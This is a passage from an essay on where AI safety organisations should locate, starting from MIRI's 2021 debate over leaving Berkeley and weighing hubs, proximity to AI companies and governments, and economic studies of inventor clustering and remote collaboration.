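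Orinda was the best suggestion in the thread. It offered the quiet that MIRI's researchers had liked in 2020 while avoiding the worst of the hiring problem, and the move would have been far easier to reverse. It also improved on Claire's suburb. People from the community had looked at Moraga the previous autumn and come back discouraged by its scattered houses, missing pavements and lack of anywhere to meet, but MIRI wanted seclusion. Moving there would not have addressed MIRI's complaints about California itself, including its government, smoke and local culture. MIRI did not answer in the thread, so outsiders can't tell whether those complaints were why it ruled Orinda out.

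### Waiting for an answer

The delay was a problem for some readers. One wrote that it was "decision o'clock" about where to live next, and asked MIRI for an answer, ideally that week, if its new location was going to matter. The decision came nine days later than Bensinger had hoped, which was awkward for anyone with a lease to renew, though not a long delay for an organisation buying land. Several people had also said they might move if a community formed around MIRI, so they were waiting for one another as well as for MIRI.

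Some may have thought the move was settled. Scott Alexander wrote in his blog post *Links For May* (2021) that MIRI "is leaving the Bay Area" for a small town with affordable land, where it might build a campus, and that only the site was undecided. Bensinger had been more cautious about both the move and the campus.

Alexander warned in the same post that two or three of his links usually turn out to be wrong or misleading, and promised to highlight important corrections later. The MIRI item has no correction. *MIRI*, an index of the blog's references to the institute, lists no further mention until *Grading My 2021 Predictions* in January 2022, so he apparently did not correct the report by name in 2021. The January post returned to his three forecasts of where MIRI would go. MIRI had not moved, and he scored a 20 per cent forecast as an 80 per cent forecast of the opposite, so all three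 should have counted in his favour.

### Did the objections change MIRI's mind?

Borgeson wrote that he had read all the feedback he could find in the comments, in emails and on Facebook, and called it "important input". Readers had told him about two of the problems he gave for Bellingham, isolation and dark winters. MIRI had been worried about Lyme disease before anyone replied. His main reason, uncertainty about strategy, resembles the warning about an institute in the woods, but he attributed it to MIRI's December update rather than to a reader.

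He did not mention partners' jobs, hiring or the damage to the Bay Area community. The word "isolated" could cover some of these concerns, but MIRI never publicly accepted Claire's central argument that it should give the community more weight in the decision. We can't tell from the comments how widely people shared her view, because commenters chose to take part and many were promoting a town. MIRI eventually did what Claire had recommended seven months earlier, but mostly for different reasons.

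## Where should an AI safety organisation be based?

Readers of Bensinger's post were arguing about where one 28-person institute should be based, but the founders of any AI safety organisation have to weigh similar considerations. Founders now have more locations to choose from than MIRI had in 2021, because governments and AI companies have since put a lot of money and staff into places other than Berkeley.

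### Where they are now

Most AI safety researchers and staff are in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford or Washington, according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay in favour of spreading the field out. It lists Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge as smaller centres. Some of these cities have a shared office for small organisations and independent researchers, such as Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and LISA in London.

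The big centres grew up for different reasons. The Bay Area has OpenAI, Anthropic and, in Berkeley, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can copy themselves and act on their own. London has Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, which grew out of a summit in 2023 and tests new models for dangerous abilities. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception in models, is also headquartered there. Oxford became a centre largely because the philosophers who founded effective altruism happened to live there.

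Britain attracted more money in autumn 2026. Nvidia, the American chip company, is investing $250 million in British AI safety research, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*. Ten days later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the backers of a £100 million British laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

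Washington is growing as a hub too. GovAI, an AI policy think tank that began at Yale in 2016 and has a British subsidiary, announced on 13 November that it had opened a permanent office there. It hopes to expand its US policy research team "from five people to dozens" over the coming years (GovAI, 2026). It brought 13 fellows to the city in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, each for three months of full-time work. It also runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

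GovAI did this by opening an office and hiring people for it, so its existing staff did not all have to move. This avoids most of the expense of MIRI's plan. The approach suits an organisation whose teams can work in different places, whereas MIRI wanted to leave Berkeley mainly so that its researchers could be together.

### Near the companies

Many of the people qualified to do technical safety research already work at AI companies. An engineer in San Francisco can leave one of them for a nonprofit across the bay without selling a house or asking a partner to change jobs, and can go back if the nonprofit fails. People who socialise with the companies' staff also hear earlier which problems the companies are struggling with. A company is probably more likely to adopt a safety technique if its engineers know and trust the people who invented it.

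The AI Security Institute offers some evidence for this. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, reports that hiring leading researchers from DeepMind and other AI companies helped the institute gain the companies' trust. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it test their models before release. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to evaluate it.

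But only one of those four companies has its headquarters in London. Being near DeepMind seems to have helped the institute hire, and those hires then helped it gain access to companies thousands of miles away. Herbie Bradley, who helped set the institute up, credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. The institute is also part of a government that shares intelligence closely with the United States. A small nonprofit lacks that standing, so it has more to gain from knowing the companies' staff personally.

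### Near government

GovAI was sending comments to American federal agencies by 2022, years before it had permanent staff in Washington. So an organisation can do policy research from almost anywhere. Teaching an evening course to congressional staff, or knowing which of them is drafting a bill, is much harder from another continent.

It matters which government an organisation is near. Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. But the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or other governments. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can likewise use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on international limits for AI, but needs the United States and China to take part.

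This favours Washington for anyone who wants binding rules on American companies. The same reasoning would also favour having somebody in Beijing, though no Chinese city appears among the essay's centres.

### Away from both

Someone whose friends and housemates work at AI companies, and whose next employer is likely to be one, may find it hard to say that those companies should stop what they are doing. This is the main argument for basing a safety organisation away from them. It also applies to Washington, where think-tank staff often hope to work in government later.

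A commenter in the 2020 discussion about leaving Berkeley argued that a single hub was a single point of failure, because one dangerous idea or set of bad norms could spread through nearly everyone at once and hostile outsiders would have only one place to attack. The commenter also expected a hub to absorb the biases of the society around it, and was quite worried about those of the Bay Area. The commenter granted that the Bay Area had a "huge advantage" in being so close to power and to the place doing most to shape the future, and wanted other hubs to become stronger alongside it.

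This is a good argument about the field as a whole, but a weaker one about any particular organisation. If nearly everyone is in Berkeley, the field gains some protection when one group leaves, but that group has to pay for the move and loses its neighbours. Each organisation might sensibly stay even though all of them would prefer the field to be more spread out. Funders are better placed to solve this problem because they support many groups and can pay some to be elsewhere.

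Being outside the Bay Area doesn't guarantee independence from AI companies, either. Three of the biggest are backing the new British biosecurity laboratory, and Koopman reported a warning that Nvidia's investment could deepen Britain's dependence on American technology. A group in Berkeley that takes no money from AI companies may well be freer to criticise them than one in London that does.

### More cities

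The essay on hubs proposes shared offices in more cities, each housing new organisations, independent researchers, student groups and people with remote jobs. It names Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with plenty of technology workers but no such office.

The essay's best argument concerns mid-career people. A new graduate can move to Berkeley for a job fairly easily, but a 45-year-old with a mortgage, a working spouse and children at school often can't, however worried they are about AI. Some of these people would also be good founders. The essay adds that Britain and the Bay Area have developed different priorities, and that arguments between them improve the work on both sides.

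Its author concedes four objections:

- Setting up a hub well takes a lot of time from people who could do other valuable things.
- A city needs a hub before its community can grow, but it is hard to justify a shared office before there is anyone to use it.
- Hubs are expensive, though the author thinks money is not generally what holds AI safety back.
- Being concentrated in one place might be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London does more harm than good.

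The last objection could defeat the whole proposal, but it matters less for people who were never going to move. A Seattle office would add people to the field if it recruited local engineers with families, but persuading Berkeley researchers to move there would mostly relocate people already in the field. The second objection has some basis in the community's history. In the 2020 discussion, one participant described New York as having long been a second hub for rationalists, and suspected that the community had never had enough people or commitment to sustain several hubs.

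A hub also has to be small enough for its members to meet often. In a later debate about moving effective altruism's American centre to the East Coast, a commenter suggested that any two people in a hub should be able to meet every week. Oxford and London are roughly close enough together for that, but Boston, New York and Washington are not. A strong hub can also isolate people who live elsewhere. Another participant in the debate, who had lived for years in Utah, the centre of the Mormon church, said that members outside Utah often felt isolated and drifted away.

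### A donor's preference

One donor, who published a long annual review of AI safety research to help others decide where to give, had only a mild preference for funding projects outside the Bay Area. In both the 2018 and 2021 editions, the donor described the area as extremely expensive and as politically and socially dysfunctional. The donor also thought that centralisation was bad in general, that almost anywhere would be a better centre than Berkeley, and that some funders favoured groups near them.

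A researcher supported by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. The researcher wrote that working near a major centre of AI research was a significant advantage, though London and Montreal offered it too. The researcher added that only about half of CHAI's staff were involved with effective altruism or the rationalists, so the health of those communities mattered less to CHAI than the reviewer supposed. The reviewer replied that the objection was partly to those communities and partly to the region's wider culture, but had given money to CHAI anyway.

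Another commenter on the 2021 review proposed settling the matter by comparing organisations that do similar work: OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's research on the long-term future with that of institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, and CHAI with researchers at Oxford and DeepMind. The commenter thought people had moved between these organisations often enough to make the comparison meaningful.

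The matched organisations differ in much more than location. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies are hardly independent tests of the Bay Area's effect on research. DeepMind has had Google's money and computers since 2014. Open Philanthropy did its research largely to guide its own grants, while the Oxford philosophers were writing for other academics, so it is not obvious how to judge which did better. If the Bay Area groups did better, the cause might be their founders, budgets or choice of problems. It might also be that the ambitious people who move to California would have done well anywhere.

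Studying researchers who changed cities would remove some of these differences, since it compares each person's work before and after the move. But people usually move for a better job, with better colleagues or more computing power, and any of those could improve their research.

The reviewer doubted that the comparison would work, because there were so few organisations and the data were messy. The reviewer also thought it would hardly matter, since someone who has read CHAI's papers can judge them directly and learns little more from knowing where it is based. That is a good answer for a donor choosing among established groups, but it doesn't help a founder, who has to choose a city before there are any papers to read. The commenter then asked about a new organisation in the Bay Area compared with one elsewhere, but added that there was no need to reply.

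### What happens when inventors move

Economists have tried the same kind of comparison with far more people. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors, using patents filed between 1971 and 2007. The ten largest clusters held 69 per cent of the inventors in computer science and 77 per cent of those in semiconductors. Inventors who moved to a city with many others in their field then produced more and better patents. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Moretti (2019) estimated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would cut the number of American patents by about 11 per cent.

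These results would strongly support staying in Berkeley, but they may not show cause and effect. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment on Moretti's study, Wiebe found two serious problems. One was in Moretti's test of whether big clusters were simply attracting inventors who were already becoming more productive. The test compared inventors before and after they moved, but it did not use the change in cluster size that each move produced. When Wiebe included that change, the effect disappeared. There may never have been an effect, or errors in the data about who had moved may have hidden a real one.

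Moretti had also used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate cluster growth that was unrelated to local conditions, such as a subsidy. Wiebe found a coding error in that calculation, and correcting it removed this result as well. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original, has accepted the comment, according to the blog post *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026). Inventors in big clusters do patent more, but this study is no longer proof that the cluster is the reason. The 11 per cent estimate depends on the same disputed effect.

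Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the camera company Kodak declined between 1996 and 2007. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports that other inventors in the city lost an estimated 20 to 32 per cent of their productivity compared with inventors elsewhere. This comparison doesn't depend on people choosing to move, but Rochester may have had other troubles. If the estimate is right, it supports both sides. Inventors benefit from having others nearby, but a community that grows up around one large company or funder can suffer badly when that company or funder declines.

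### What happens when teams work apart

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) examined whether teams do better when their members are in the same city. They analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020, and scored each by how later work cited it. A paper counts as developing existing ideas if later papers cite it together with the older work it drew on, and as disruptive if they cite it without that older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the 2001 human genome paper scores slightly below zero.

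About 28 per cent of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, against 22 per cent when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67 to 55 per cent. Most of the gap disappeared once Lin and colleagues controlled for factors such as field, period, team size and the individual authors, leaving a fall from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent for patents. If distance causes that difference, a remote group that writes 20 papers a year loses one disruptive paper every five or six years. Papers by distant teams did better on the usual measure of success, receiving more citations on average.

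Lin and colleagues analysed author contribution statements from nearly 90,000 papers and found that the same scientist helped conceive the research 63 per cent of the time in a local team and 51 per cent in a remote one. Remote teams were also worse at including junior people. When two distant co-authors had similar citation records, they conceived the research together 33 per cent of the time, but this fell to 23 per cent when one had vastly more citations. In local teams, such a gap barely mattered. This should concern AI safety organisations, because the field is trying to train many newcomers quickly.

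Another possible explanation is that a team that already has an idea may seek a distant specialist to run a particular experiment. The "remote" teams in this study were also spread over two or more cities, mostly before the pandemic, and are not the same as colleagues who talk on video every day.

Moretti counted how many people in the same field were in the same city, while Lin and colleagues measured the distance between members of a team. A campus near Bellingham would have kept MIRI's researchers together but moved them away from the rest of their field. Letting staff scatter while keeping an office in Berkeley does roughly the opposite. The finding that being close to one's own team helps has held up better so far, but the advantage is small.

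Patents and citations are poor measures of whether research makes AI safer. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, a study of the same problem inside companies, points out that patents reveal little about how people there come up with ideas. After the AI Security Institute found those weaknesses in GPT-5, OpenAI fixed them, a useful result that patent data would not show. Citation counts would miss most of MIRI's research, which it kept private, and would treat an influential mistake as a breakthrough if enough people built on it. A founder can learn something from the studies about how people in general produce new ideas together, but not whether Berkeley is a good place to work out how to control an AI system.

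### Matching the place to the work

With evidence this thin, a founder should probably start from what the staff will do all day.

Researchers who experiment on the newest AI models need skilled engineers, a lot of computing power and, often, cooperation from the companies. The Bay Area is the obvious place for them, and London is a reasonable alternative for anyone who values distance from Silicon Valley. The computers and models don't have to be nearby, so the main advantage of either place is the people. A well-known team might manage in Boston or Toronto, but a new, unknown one would find it harder to hire there.

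Policy staff should be near the officials they want to persuade, at least for meetings. Researchers who write the reports can live elsewhere, as GovAI's did for years, and so can people whose job is to reach the public.

Theorists need the least from a city. They can do mathematics without a laboratory or an AI company nearby, and quiet may help them. They do seem to need one another, particularly when an idea is still too vague to write down and a junior colleague might see what is wrong with it. A small town could suit a group of theorists if nearly all of them were willing to move and expected to keep doing theory for years.
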